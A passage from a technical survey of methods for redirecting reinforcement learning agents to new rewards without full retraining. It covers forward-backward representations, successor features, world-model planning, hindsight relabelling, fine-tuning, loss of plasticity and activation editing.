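So $F\cdot z_r$ is the true value of the policy $\pi_{z_r}$ under the new reward. By definition, this policy takes the action with the highest $F\cdot z_r$ in every state, and a policy that always takes the best action according to its own values is optimal.

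As a two-dimensional example of the average, let $B$ be $(1/\rho, 0)$ on the key's square, $(0, 1/\rho)$ on the sword's and $(0,0)$ elsewhere. If 200 of 10,000 records show the agent on the key, then $\rho$ is 0.02 there and the first entry of $B$ is 50. With a reward of 1 for the key, the first entry of the average is $200 \times 50 / 10{,}000 = 1$. In general, $z_r$ is the pair of rewards for the key and sword, and $F$ is the pair of totals from the table above. A reward for the torch has no effect in this version either, because $F\cdot B$ is 0 on square 4 even for policies that go there.

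With six dimensions, one for each square, $z_r$ is the full list of rewards, and both FB conditions hold exactly. But the representation then stores a separate visit count for every square, so it doesn't simplify anything.

To learn $F$ and $B$, the agent needs only transitions. At each update, it draws a random $z$, a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ and an unrelated state $s^+$ from the records. The loss, in the form that Touati and colleagues use, is

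$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s^+) - \gamma\,\bar F(s',\pi_z(s'),z)\cdot \bar B(s^+)\right)^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\right].$$

The first term makes the predicted visits to $s^+$ from the current state agree with $\gamma$ times the predicted visits from the next state. The second raises the prediction for the state the agent reached. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target from moving too quickly. An extra term fixes the scale of $B$, because training could otherwise double $F$ and halve $B$ without changing their product.

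The designers can specify a task in several ways. If they have a formula for the reward, the agent computes $z$ by averaging $B(s)r(s)$ over stored records. To reach a single state $g$, it can set $z = B(g)$. To make the robot arm put parts in the box and keep off the tray, the designers could set $z = B(\text{box}) - \lambda B(\text{tray})$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for touching the tray.

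If a person scores individual records, the task vector depends on which records are sampled. Suppose the box appears in one record in 1,000 and the person scores 500 randomly chosen records. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of them shows the box, in which case the task vector contains no information about the box.

### When FB policies are optimal

Touati and Ollivier's optimality theorem covers every bounded reward, but it assumes that both FB conditions hold exactly for every $z$. Training only approximates them. If $F\cdot B$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over the data, from every starting state and action, then the policy's value is at most

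$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\max|r|}{1-\gamma}$$

below the best. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, an agent can earn at most 100. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10, $\varepsilon$ has to be 0.033 or less. The quantity that $F\cdot B$ estimates averages 100, so this means an accuracy of about one part in 3,000. The bound describes the worst case, and a policy with much larger errors may do well, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

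The data also have to cover the relevant states. Touati and Ollivier say plainly that FB doesn't solve exploration.

Even with perfect data, a finite $d$ causes a further loss. The agent's policy depends on the reward only through the $d$ numbers in $z_r$, so any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with $B$ has no effect. Touati and colleagues explain that for finite $d$ in continuous spaces, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the entries of $B$. So FB, like successor features, covers a $d$-dimensional family of rewards. Its advantage is that the family is learned during training, and engineers can enlarge it by raising $d$ without designing more features.

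Touati and Ollivier found that too small a dimension mostly blurs rewards locally but preserves long-range behaviour. In the row of squares, a small $B$ might still separate left from right but fail to distinguish the sword's square from the one next to it. Designers who know what future rewards will depend on can reduce the problem by training $B$ on that part of the state alone. For *Ms. Pac-Man*, Touati and Ollivier used only the player's position, so the reward could be any function of that position but could not depend on where the ghosts are.

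### Three sources of error

All these methods are optimal in theory but lose accuracy in practice. Di Ventura and colleagues split the gap between the best value and the agent's value into three parts. Inference error occurs when the agent cannot fully derive a policy from its stored representation. Reward error occurs when the task description distorts the reward, and approximation error occurs when the agent hasn't learned the intended quantities accurately during training.

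| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with GPI | No suitable policy in the library | Reward not linear in the features | Errors in $\psi$ for each stored policy |
| Universal successor features | None | Reward not linear in the features | Errors in $\psi$ across all weights |
| FB | $F\cdot B$ cannot match the successor measure | None | Errors in the learned $F$ and $B$ |
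| Reward-conditioned values | None | Different rewards share a code | Errors in the learned values |

Under these bounds, with $\gamma = 0.95$, an error of up to 0.01 per state in how the features represent the reward can lower the agent's return by up to 0.4, because the error may recur at every step.

To measure the three parts, Di Ventura and colleagues used Four Rooms, a grid with 104 squares and four actions, which is small enough that they could compute the best policies and all visit counts exactly. Each reward was highest at a goal square and fell off smoothly around it. For the two methods based on successor features, they divided the grid into blocks and gave each block a feature that was 1 inside it and 0 outside. They varied the number of features, for example from nine blocks of up to 16 squares each to 104 blocks of one square.

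As the blocks became smaller, the reward error of both feature-based methods fell to zero, since one feature per square can express any reward. But GPI's inference error rose, because the same few stored policies had to cover a much larger space of tasks. Universal successor features have no inference error, but their approximation error grew with the number of features. FB's largest error was inference error, which fell as the dimension rose, while its approximation error grew. Di Ventura and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch", as the total error was of similar size for all three methods.

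FB has no reward error partly because of how the errors are classified. A low-dimensional $B$ does discard part of the reward, as the torch example shows, but this loss counts as part of the mismatch between $F\cdot B$ and the successor measure. Di Ventura and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are closely related.

The experiment also used simple interpolation between training tasks instead of deep networks, and computed $B$ directly instead of training it. It shows convincingly that reducing one error can increase another, but is much weaker evidence about how large each error would be for a robot that learns from images.

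The results suggest that the source of error depends on the method when new tasks differ from those in training. For universal successor features and FB, approximation error increases because the networks have to extrapolate to unfamiliar weights or task vectors. For GPI, inference error increases because the library lacks suitable policies. Engineers can fix this by adding a policy, whereas a network that generalizes badly may need training on a wider range of tasks.

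### Choosing features for the tasks that will come

FB learns the features that best describe where policies go. Ollivier objects that FB has "no reason to be optimal" by the usual standard for zero-shot methods, which is average return on a set of test tasks. He argues that researchers who know how likely each task is should choose the features that maximize that average. For example, an agent that will only ever fetch keys and swords is better off with two features for those objects than with two that summarize its movements in general.

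Usually nobody knows the distribution of future tasks, and most of Ollivier's paper addresses this case. He proves that one can still train features directly for average return under several deliberately uninformative assumptions about that distribution. One is white noise, which gives every state an independent random reward. Another makes rewards similar in nearby states, and a third puts rewards on a few random states.

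His first result is that when several rewards share a task vector $z$, the agent can't tell them apart, so its best policy is the optimal one for their average. For white-noise rewards, that average is the weighted sum of features that successor features already use, which gives the method a justification it had lacked. The same result suggests that FB should train its policies directly on the reward implied by $B$ and $z$ rather than through $F$. The two approaches agree only if $F$ is perfect.

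However, optimizing for the average can oddly favor a feature that ignores most of the squares an agent could be rewarded for reaching. Suppose the agent can move to any of 104 squares and stay there, each square has an independent reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent has only one feature. If the feature compares the total reward in the left half of the grid with that in the right half, going to a square in the better half earns about 0.08 per step on average, because the totals give little information about any one square. If the feature instead compares just two squares and ignores the other 102, the agent can go to the better of the two and earn an average of 0.56 per step.

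Ollivier shows that such narrow features are optimal in this kind of environment for any normally distributed rewards, even smooth ones, when $\gamma$ is close to 1. He takes this as a sign that these assumptions don't resemble the tasks people care about, and suggests mixing several kinds of random reward. He says it is unclear how much this would help, and the paper is purely theoretical. His criticism is strongest when the designers know their tasks. Otherwise, training FB to describe the environment's long-term dynamics may be as sensible as choosing any artificial distribution of rewards.

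TD-JEPA, a method from 2026, addresses a different weakness in the choice of features. Universal successor features usually involve one training objective for $\phi$ and another for $\psi$, and nothing ensures that the first produces features whose totals are easy to predict. As Di Ventura and colleagues describe it, TD-JEPA trains the features and a predictor $T$ of their totals with a single loss:

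$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert T(\phi(s),a,w) - \bar\phi(s') - \gamma\,\bar T(\bar\phi(s'),a',w)\right\rVert^2\right].$$

The bars again mark slowly updated copies. This is the recursion for successor features, but it now trains the features too. By itself, this loss is also zero if $\phi$ and $T$ return zero for everything, so training needs another way to rule out that useless solution. Touati and colleagues note that FB's loss has no such solution. TD-JEPA is also still limited to rewards that are roughly linear in the features it learns.

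### A policy that depends on its own values

In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) question whether FB can achieve its theoretical guarantee. They prove that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. Four Rooms has 416 such pairs, but a robot with continuous movements has infinitely many, so no finite-dimensional representation could be exact for it. They also show that with fewer dimensions, the error in the optimal values is arbitrarily large for some rewards.

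This is consistent with Touati and Ollivier's error bound, which is proportional to the largest reward. If $B$ maps a reward to a task vector of zero, the agent estimates the reward's value as 0, and multiplying the reward by a million multiplies the error by a million. At either scale, the agent follows the policy for that zero vector, which has no connection with what the designers wanted.

They also criticize the training, because $F$ should predict where $\pi_z$ goes, but $\pi_z$ is itself derived from the current $F$. For a fixed policy, each round of exact updates multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates are guaranteed to converge to a single answer. Ordinary Q-learning keeps this property even though its policy also changes, because a small change in the estimates changes the best available value only a little.

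In FB, a small error in $F$ can cause a large change in the visits that $F$ should predict. Suppose the reward is 1 for the key and 1.11 for the sword. From square 3, they are worth 0.900 and 0.899, so a tiny error can send the agent right to the sword instead of left to the key. The correct visits then jump from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.81). Zheng and colleagues found that the standard proof of convergence fails for FB. Training did struggle to converge in their small test problems, although the failure of the proof doesn't by itself show that training goes wrong.

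Zheng and colleagues propose one-step FB, which learns $F$ and $B$ only for the policy that collected the data. This policy never changes, so the loop disappears. Given a reward, the agent takes the action that would be best if it followed that policy afterwards. They report errors 100,000 times smaller than FB's in the small problems and an average improvement of 24 per cent on ten benchmark domains.

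However, the smaller errors are measured against an easier target. One-step FB can predict the old policy's visits almost perfectly and still choose bad actions. Suppose the records come from an agent that moves left or right with equal probability at every square. If only the sword gives a reward, stepping right from square 3 has a value of 0.37 and stepping left has a value of 0.09, so one-step FB correctly chooses right.

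If the key gives a reward of 1 and the sword 1.3, as in the second column of weights above, the best choice is still to go right, for a return of 1.05. But an agent that picks each move by coin toss often reaches the nearer key before it gets to the sword, so stepping left looks better (0.74) than stepping right (0.69). One-step FB therefore goes left and gets a return of 0.9. Di Ventura and colleagues note that the method isn't guaranteed to be optimal, even when the data cover every state and action. The benchmark results suggest that a reliable single step of improvement often works better than an unreliable attempt at the optimum.

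The Proto Successor Measure avoids the loop while still aiming for the optimal policy. Every policy's visit counts are weighted combinations of the same basic patterns, which the agent learns without any reward. When given a reward, the agent searches for the weights that earn the most without making any visit count negative. Each new reward therefore requires solving a constrained optimization problem, so the method fails the strict test of instant extraction.

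### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some goals can't be expressed by any reward function because they concern the overall pattern of the agent's visits, which no sum of rewards can single out. Suppose the designers want the agent to fetch the key in half of its episodes and the sword in the other half. If they make one item worth more from square 3, always fetching that item is best. If they make both worth the same, every mixture is equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer an even split.

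*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary FB can miss such goals even with perfect training. Its policies may all be deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same state. Deterministic policies are enough for any sum of rewards, but not for goals that require randomness, such as trying two actions equally often.

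Soft FB, a variant of FB, gives the agent a bonus for unpredictable actions during training. The length of the task vector, from 0 to 1, controls the size of the bonus. At 0 the agent acts completely at random, and close to 1 it behaves like ordinary FB. Lengths in between give policies that favour the task to varying degrees.

Bagatella and colleagues prove that for any goal that is a smooth function of the visits, some task vector gives a policy arbitrarily close to the best one. The proof assumes perfect training and a high enough dimension, and it doesn't show how to find the vector. In a simple test environment, they drew 1,024 task vectors at random, predicted the visits for each and kept the best.

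With a separate model to predict the visits, the score for exploring as evenly as possible rose from 0.37 to 0.90, while the score on ordinary rewards stayed at 0.99. The score on a task with a constraint rose from 0 to 0.65, but the three runs varied so much that this average is unreliable.

The policies in these tests also drew their actions from a bell curve. Because a bell curve has only one peak, such a policy cannot choose sharply left and sharply right with equal probability without sometimes going straight ahead. A robot that steers by a continuous angle and must split its trips evenly between a key on one side and a sword on the other would need a more flexible policy network.

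## Planning, relabelled data and further training

Successor features and FB do most of their computation before the reward is known, and they cover only rewards that their features or task vectors can express. An agent can instead keep something less processed, such as a model of its environment, its old records or its trained weights. Each new reward then takes more computation and sometimes more experience, but the designers don't have to compress the reward into a short list of numbers.

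### Searching a learned model

In the row of six squares, planning meant working backwards through a table of transitions. When the agent sees camera images instead, a learned world model has to replace the table. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and a predictor estimates which latent state will follow each action. Neither depends on the reward, so both can stay the same when the reward changes.

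Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built an early agent of this kind, Plan2Explore. It first explores without a reward. Alongside the world model, it trains five small networks to predict the encoding of the next image, and gives itself a bonus wherever their predictions $\mu_k$ differ:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert \mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\right\rVert^2, \qquad K = 5.$$

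Here $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction. The five networks start from different weights, so their predictions differ in situations they haven't trained on and converge as data accumulate. In front of a television showing static, they all end up predicting the average picture, so the bonus disappears. The agent trains its exploration policy on episodes simulated by the world model, so it can head for places where it expects disagreement before it has visited them.

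When the designers supply a reward function, Plan2Explore computes the reward for every step in its replay buffer and trains a network to predict rewards from latent states. It then trains a new policy entirely on imagined episodes. Sekar and colleagues call this zero-shot because the agent takes no new steps in the environment, although the method wouldn't meet Di Ventura and colleagues' stricter definition.

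On 20 simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 564 points after 3.5 million steps without rewards. Dreamer, which is the same kind of agent but received the task's reward throughout, averaged 695, and a version that explored with random actions averaged 342. Plan2Explore came close to Dreamer on some tasks but not others, though Sekar and colleagues say that it almost matches Dreamer. It scored 793 against Dreamer's 829 at swinging up a pendulum, but 183 against 921 at making a four-legged robot walk. In a separate test on eight tasks, the agent explored for a million steps and then practised each task for 150,000 steps with its reward. It scored 644, against 700 for Dreamer.

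More recent work applies the same idea with different components. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses disagreement to pretrain a DreamerV3 world model for simulated driving. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) takes a robot policy that already follows written instructions and fine-tunes it for new tasks inside a world model trained on task-free behaviour. An existing vision-language model supplies the rewards, so nobody has to write a reward formula.

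An agent can also do without a policy network and search the model each time it acts. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, call their version PLDM. It encodes the current image $s_0$ and a goal image $g$, predicts the latent states $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_H$ that a sequence of actions would produce, and adds up their distances from the goal:

$$C(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left\lVert h(g) - \hat z_t \right\rVert, \qquad \hat z_t = f(\hat z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \quad \hat z_0 = h(s_0).$$

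Here $h$ is the encoder and $f$ is the predictor. The planner samples many action sequences, combines those with the lowest cost, carries out the first action and then plans again from the new image.

To test a change of task, Sobal and colleagues took a model trained for reaching goals and put a minus sign in front of $C$, so that the agent tried to get as far as possible from the place in the image. They set that place to the position of a second agent that was chasing the first. The fleeing agent escaped more often than an agent based on Hilbert representations whose direction of movement they had also reversed. Neither agent was trained further. However, planning at every step made PLDM about 100 times slower to run than agents with a policy network.

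A goal image is hard to get if nobody has done the task before. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, instead predict the future in a space that video and text share, so the planner can measure how well a predicted outcome matches a written instruction. Their planner solved 87 per cent of 288 simulated tasks with new instructions and new visual details, while ten robot policies fine-tuned to follow instructions averaged 22 per cent. This is good evidence that people can specify new goals for a planner in words, although the result depends on the shared space capturing what the instruction means.

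### Plans that work only in the model

Suppose the robot arm's world model was trained on thousands of movements between the bin and the tray, but none to the left of the tray. It will still make a prediction for a swing to the left, and might predict that the part passes straight through the side of the bin. A plan picked at random would seldom rely on this mistake. A planner is more likely to choose one that does, because it compares hundreds of plans and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost, which may be low only because the model is wrong.

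The problem is worst where data are scarce. For example, a planner might choose among 300 candidate plans. Of these, 270 pass through familiar states and have a true cost of 3, and the model's errors in predicting their costs have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 30 pass through unfamiliar states and have a true cost of 4, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost is on average about 2.7 among the familiar plans and 2.0 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner therefore picks an unfamiliar plan about 96 per cent of the time, although every familiar plan is better. With ten times as many candidates of each kind, the chosen plan's predicted cost falls to about 1.1, but its true cost is still 4.

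*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how this develops over a long plan. The search selects actions unlike those in the training data, and these lead the model into latent states that were rare or absent in training. Small errors then accumulate because each prediction is the starting point for the next. The paper proposes carrying out the planned actions, recording what happens, and training the model on the result. This works only if the agent can go back to the environment after the goal changes.

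Collecting more data beforehand also helps, but the theoretical guarantees are weak until there are a great many episodes. For environments with few states, *World Action Planner* (2026) uses Jin and colleagues' result to bound how much a planner can lose under any reward after $K$ episodes of exploration. The bound is informative only once $K$ exceeds about $H^3S^2A$, which is 40 million episodes for 100 states ($S$), four actions ($A$) and ten steps ($H$).

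Sobal and colleagues tested the effect of missing data in a world of two rooms joined by a door. Normally, about 35 per cent of the recorded paths went through the door, and PLDM reached goals in the other room 80 per cent of the time. When every recorded path stayed in one room, its success rate fell to 34 per cent. The agent based on Hilbert representations succeeded every time with either dataset, so an agent can still reach the other room without recorded paths through the door if its representation generalizes well.

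The experiment doesn't show how many of PLDM's failures came from plans that looked good only in the model. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured such plans in three published world models. One of the planners it tested samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around them and repeats. On a task that required going through a door in a wall, the researchers carried out the planner's current plan after every round. The plan succeeded on 56 per cent of the problems after 11 rounds but only 39 per cent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the planner failed on 52 per cent of the problems it had solved after at least one round.

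Mislabelled data, rather than a lack of data, caused the failures in this task. Some position labels in the training data did not match the images, and the planner exploited what the model had learned from them. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels succeeded 82 per cent of the time. In a task where a robot arm moved a cube, the planner lost 16 per cent of the problems it had solved, even though only 3 per cent of its actions were outside the range of the training data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) likewise cautions that an optimized plan can be wrong even when it stays within the training data. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tried, the planner lost at least 14 per cent of the problems it had solved.

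These plans are hard to detect by looking at the predictions. Tian and colleagues tried several measures of how unusual the predicted states were, but none reliably separated the failures from the successes, because the search had already selected for a normal-looking future that ended at the goal. They then trained a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This raised success in the wall task from 39 to 76 per cent and added at most about 3 per cent to planning time in their tests.

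A planner can also use several models and penalize plans on which they disagree. Plan2Explore does the reverse and seeks out disagreement while exploring. An agent has most to learn where its models disagree, so it should also be most wary of promising plans there.

### New rewards on old records

Relabelling means recomputing the rewards in the replay buffer and training on the result. It needs no model of the environment and works with methods that can learn from another policy's experience. Q-learning is one such method because its target for a recorded step depends on the reward, the next state and the current value estimates, but not on which policy chose the action. A method that averages the returns of complete episodes would learn how well the old policy does under the new reward, which is less useful.

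*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) uses relabelling to learn from failed episodes. Suppose an agent sets out for the sword and ends up on square 2. The episode earns no reward, but it shows how to reach square 2. The algorithm therefore stores each step with the original goal and again with goals that the agent reached later in the episode, and computes the reward under each goal. It trains a goal-conditioned value function $Q(s,a,g)$ on all the stored steps.

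The simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" is a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets a reward only if the whole row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that acts at random will almost never get a reward. Ordinary DQN solved the problem only up to 13 bits, while DQN with hindsight solved it up to 50. Hindsight helps because every episode ends in some pattern, and relabelling the episode with that pattern as its target makes it a success.

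Relabelling can't add an action that the agent never took. The agent that has learned to fetch the key and explores with $\epsilon = 0.1$ reaches the sword first in only about 1 in 6,900 episodes. If its buffer holds 1,000 episodes, there is an 87 per cent chance that none of them includes the sword. In that case, when the reward moves from the key to the sword, relabelling changes every reward in the buffer to 0, and the agent has nothing to learn from.

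A neural network may do worse than learn nothing, because it also estimates values for actions missing from the records. Q-learning's target uses the highest value among all actions in the next state, so it tends to select an action whose value the network has overestimated, much as a planner selects a plan whose cost the model has underestimated. An agent that can still act will eventually try the action and correct the estimate, but an agent that trains only on old records never tries it, and the error spreads to the values of earlier states.

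Sekar and colleagues showed that the data an agent collects while learning one task can be too narrow to train it for others. Dreamer collected data while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, and they then used those data to train it to run backwards, flip forwards and flip backwards. It did no better at these tasks than an agent trained on data from random actions. Plan2Explore, which controlled the same cheetah but collected its data through reward-free exploration, did well at all of them. Because the data also trained the world model, the risk of narrow data applies to planning as much as to relabelling.

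Hindsight relabelling has a further limit when goals come from the same episode. In the two-room world, Sobal and colleagues tested four goal-conditioned methods, which succeeded 86 to 96 per cent of the time with good data but only 8 to 26 per cent of the time when no recorded path went through the door. Sobal and colleagues suggest that this is because the methods never saw a starting point paired with a goal in the other room. The methods also did poorly on data from random movement. The two furthest points of such a path are only about 10 pixels apart on average, in an environment 64 pixels wide, so the goals are close to the starting points.

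### Continuing from trained weights

If the old data doesn't contain what the new reward requires, the agent has to collect new data by acting. Usually the agent is fine-tuned, which means it keeps its weights and continues training with the new reward. An agent that starts with useful behaviour will often collect useful data early. However, training changes that behaviour immediately, and an agent that has learned to explore may stop exploring before it finds the new reward.

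Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Beyond Fine-Tuning* with a method called Behavior Transfer. They first train a policy to explore Atari games without the score. They then freeze that policy and use it in two ways while training a second network on the score. First, at any step there is a small chance that the frozen policy takes over. Most of these takeovers last only one or two steps, but about 1 in 165 lasts more than 100. Second, the new network has an extra action, "do what the frozen policy would do", and learns its value as it would for any other action.

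On 12 games, Behavior Transfer reached a median score of 368, on a scale where a human scores 100. The same agent without the frozen policy scored 196. Removing either the excursions or the extra action reduced the median to 224. The agents used the extra action most often early in training and less as the second network improved.

Campos and colleagues also changed the rewards in two games. In one version of *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agent earned points only for eating ghosts and lost 10 for each dot it ate. In one version of *Hero*, it earned 1,000 points for rescuing a miner and lost 300 for blowing up a wall, although it had to blow up walls to reach the miners. The frozen policy often did very badly under these rewards, but it still helped the second network because it took the agent to places that random actions would have missed.

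Reusing the weights was less reliable. When the second network started from the frozen policy's weights, it learned faster at first, but in the games with changed rewards it often ended with a lower score than a network trained from scratch. Campos and colleagues got better results across the full set of Atari games when they copied the layers that process images and memory but gave the network a new final part that outputs values. This fits the idea that knowledge of what is on the screen carries over to a new reward, but knowledge of how to respond to it may not.

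The frozen policies trained for up to 16 billion frames, more than eight years of play at normal speed, and the second networks trained for up to 5 billion. The exploration can serve several rewards in the same game, but the later training has to be repeated for each reward.

### Searching among the policies an agent already has

Fine-tuning can be much faster if it changes only a few numbers. A behavioral foundation model is a large policy trained without a particular task, then prompted with a reward, a goal or a demonstration. FB and universal successor features produce such models. The prompt becomes a task vector $z$ with perhaps a few hundred entries, while the policy network has millions of weights, so engineers can keep the weights fixed and search for a better $z$.

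A better $z$ may exist even when the features cannot express the reward. For example, the agent with features for only the key and the sword computed weights of $(0,0)$ when the reward was for stepping onto the torch on square 4. If it instead uses the weights $(-1,-3)$, as if the reward were −1 for the key and −3 for the sword, its two stored policies take it from square 3 to square 4, and then back and forth between squares 5 and 4 forever. This gives a return of 5.26 for the torch, the best possible, although the weights don't describe the torch at all.

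Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, found the same thing in simulated robots. They developed two ways to search for $z$, both of which start from the vector $z_r$ that the model would normally compute. One, ReLA, learns a correction for the part of the reward that the features miss. It relies on the fact that values add up:

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r = Q^{\pi_z}_{\phi\cdot z_r} + Q^{\pi_z}_{r-\phi\cdot z_r}.$$

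The model already supplies the first term, so a small new network only has to learn the second. ReLA then adjusts $z$ in the direction that raises the total. The other method, LoLA, needs no new network. It runs several vectors close to the current one, each from the same state for a fixed number of steps, and moves towards those that earned more reward than the average of the others.

Across 64 tasks, the two methods improved on the original policies by about 10 to 50 per cent, depending on the model and the robot. In 20 episodes, LoLA improved performance by about 10 per cent on the simpler robots and 40 per cent on a simulated human body. Updating the whole policy network, by contrast, made performance drop at first. On the human body, the agent lost its abilities within a few steps and did not quickly regain them.

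LoLA improved steadily in every environment, but it must return to states from earlier episodes, which is possible in a simulator but not with a factory arm. ReLA does not need to do this, but its performance fell at first in some tests. Sikchi and colleagues think this is because its correction network trains on only a few new episodes, from a policy that keeps changing.

A later method chooses $z$ without any new experience. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, start from the observation that FB already predicts where each policy will go. They use this to calculate how often the policy for $z$ would visit a recorded state and action, compared with how often they occur in the data:

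$$w_z(s,a) \approx (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s_0,a_0,z)\right]\cdot B(s,a).$$

If the policy would visit a recorded situation twice as often as it appears in the data, the reward for that situation counts double. The method averages the weighted rewards over the data to estimate how well the policy would do, then adjusts $z$ to raise that estimate. It also keeps $z$ close to its starting value and penalizes extreme weights, so that a few records don't dominate the result.

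On 16 control tasks, this raised FB's average score from 593 to 627, slightly above LoLA's 617. On a harder set of maze and manipulation tasks, success rose only from 45 to 47 per cent, which is small compared with the variation between runs. Other methods did better on some tasks, such as making a four-legged robot stand, where ReLA scored 846 and the new method 660. Asadulaev and colleagues acknowledge that the new method can do little when a task requires the agent to stay in situations that the data don't cover, because there are no rewards there to reweight.

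### When a trained network learns worse than a new one

A trained network may also learn a new reward more slowly than a fresh one, or end up with a worse policy. The simplest reason is that it has become too sure of its old choice. Suppose a policy goes right with probability $p$ and left otherwise, and training adjusts the log-odds $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The expected reward $J$ then changes at the rate

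$$\frac{dJ}{d\ell} = p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{left}}).$$

The first factor is 0.25 for a new policy at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 for the confident policy at $p = 0.001$. If the designers now reward going right, the confident policy gets a learning signal about 250 times weaker. With small, exact updates, it needs about ten times as many as the new policy to reach $p = 0.99$. In practice the agent also has to estimate the learning signal from its own attempts, and it goes right in only one of every thousand.

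A common precaution is to add a multiple $\alpha$ of the policy's entropy to $J$, which rewards the policy for remaining somewhat unpredictable. If the reward for going left is 1 higher than for going right and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the probability of going right settles at about 0.7 per cent during training instead of shrinking towards 0. The bonus has to be included from the start, because its effect on $\ell$ is also proportional to $p(1-p)$ and so is small once the policy is nearly certain.

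Another reason is that networks can overfit to their first experiences. In an extreme test, Nikishin and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 steps, and it never recovered, however much experience it gained later. Their remedy was to reset the network's last layers, or the whole network if it was small, at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. On 26 Atari games with little experience, this raised one algorithm's aggregate score from about 0.38 to 0.48 of human performance.

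Even without such a bad start, a network may gradually lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. In an early version of the work, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers would achieve. Some units had stopped responding to any input, and many of the others had become redundant.

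Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a very small share of the network's units at each step, choosing the least useful ones. This kept the networks able to learn through thousands of tasks. They also found that standard training of a simulated walking robot deteriorated when the friction of the ground kept changing, while training with these small resets and a penalty on large weights held up much better.

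These experiments are only indirect evidence about redirection, because Nikishin and colleagues kept the reward the same throughout, and Dohare and colleagues changed the images or the friction. Changing a robot's reward once is also a milder test than training a network on its 2,000th task. The closest test is by Campos and colleagues, who partially reset the network by giving it a new final part when the reward changed. For the robot arm, a sensible first attempt would be to relabel the old records, keep the layers that interpret the camera images and reset the rest. If this works no better than training a new network, little is lost, because the records are still there.

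### Editing activations

Researchers can sometimes change where an agent goes without changing its weights or its reward. When a network processes an image, each layer produces numbers called activations, and researchers can overwrite some of them before they reach the next layer. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with a network that had learned to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner of the maze. When it was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, rather like the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level.

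Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, each a grid of activations, that tracked the location of the cheese. By raising the activations in one part of a grid, they could often make the mouse go to the corresponding part of the maze without moving the cheese. They describe the control as partial. Several channels carry the same information, so changing one leaves others that still track the real cheese, and the mouse still tends to head for the top right corner. It was harder to steer the mouse to squares far from the route to that corner.

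Later work has changed an agent's plans in a similar way. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found activations that represent where the agent will move and where it will push the boxes, and could make the agent follow a different route by altering them. This shows that the activations guide its behaviour, but altering them only changes how the agent solves the puzzle, while the goal stays the same.

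Once researchers have found the right activations, editing them takes almost no computation and no new experience. But finding them takes a separate research project for each network, and the method can only use distinctions that the network already makes. The maze network's activations represented the cheese's location because that information was useful during training. A robot arm's network that has only been trained to put parts on a tray may represent the tray's location in a similar way, but nothing in its training would have led it to represent a box's.

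## How redirection is tested

A fair test of whether an agent can follow a new reward must use rewards that had no influence on its training. Touati and colleagues ran such a test on simulated robots, and later studies of zero-shot methods have used much the same procedure.

The researchers first train the agent for a million updates on recorded transitions that contain no rewards, then freeze its weights. Only after that do they introduce a reward, say for making a two-legged robot run backwards. They compute this reward for 10,000 recorded states and give the agent the results, which it uses to compute its task vector. The agent then acts for a whole episode, and the researchers add up the reward it earns. For comparison, they train a separate agent on the same transitions with the reward for running backwards added to each one, and express the frozen agent's score as a percentage of this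 agent's.

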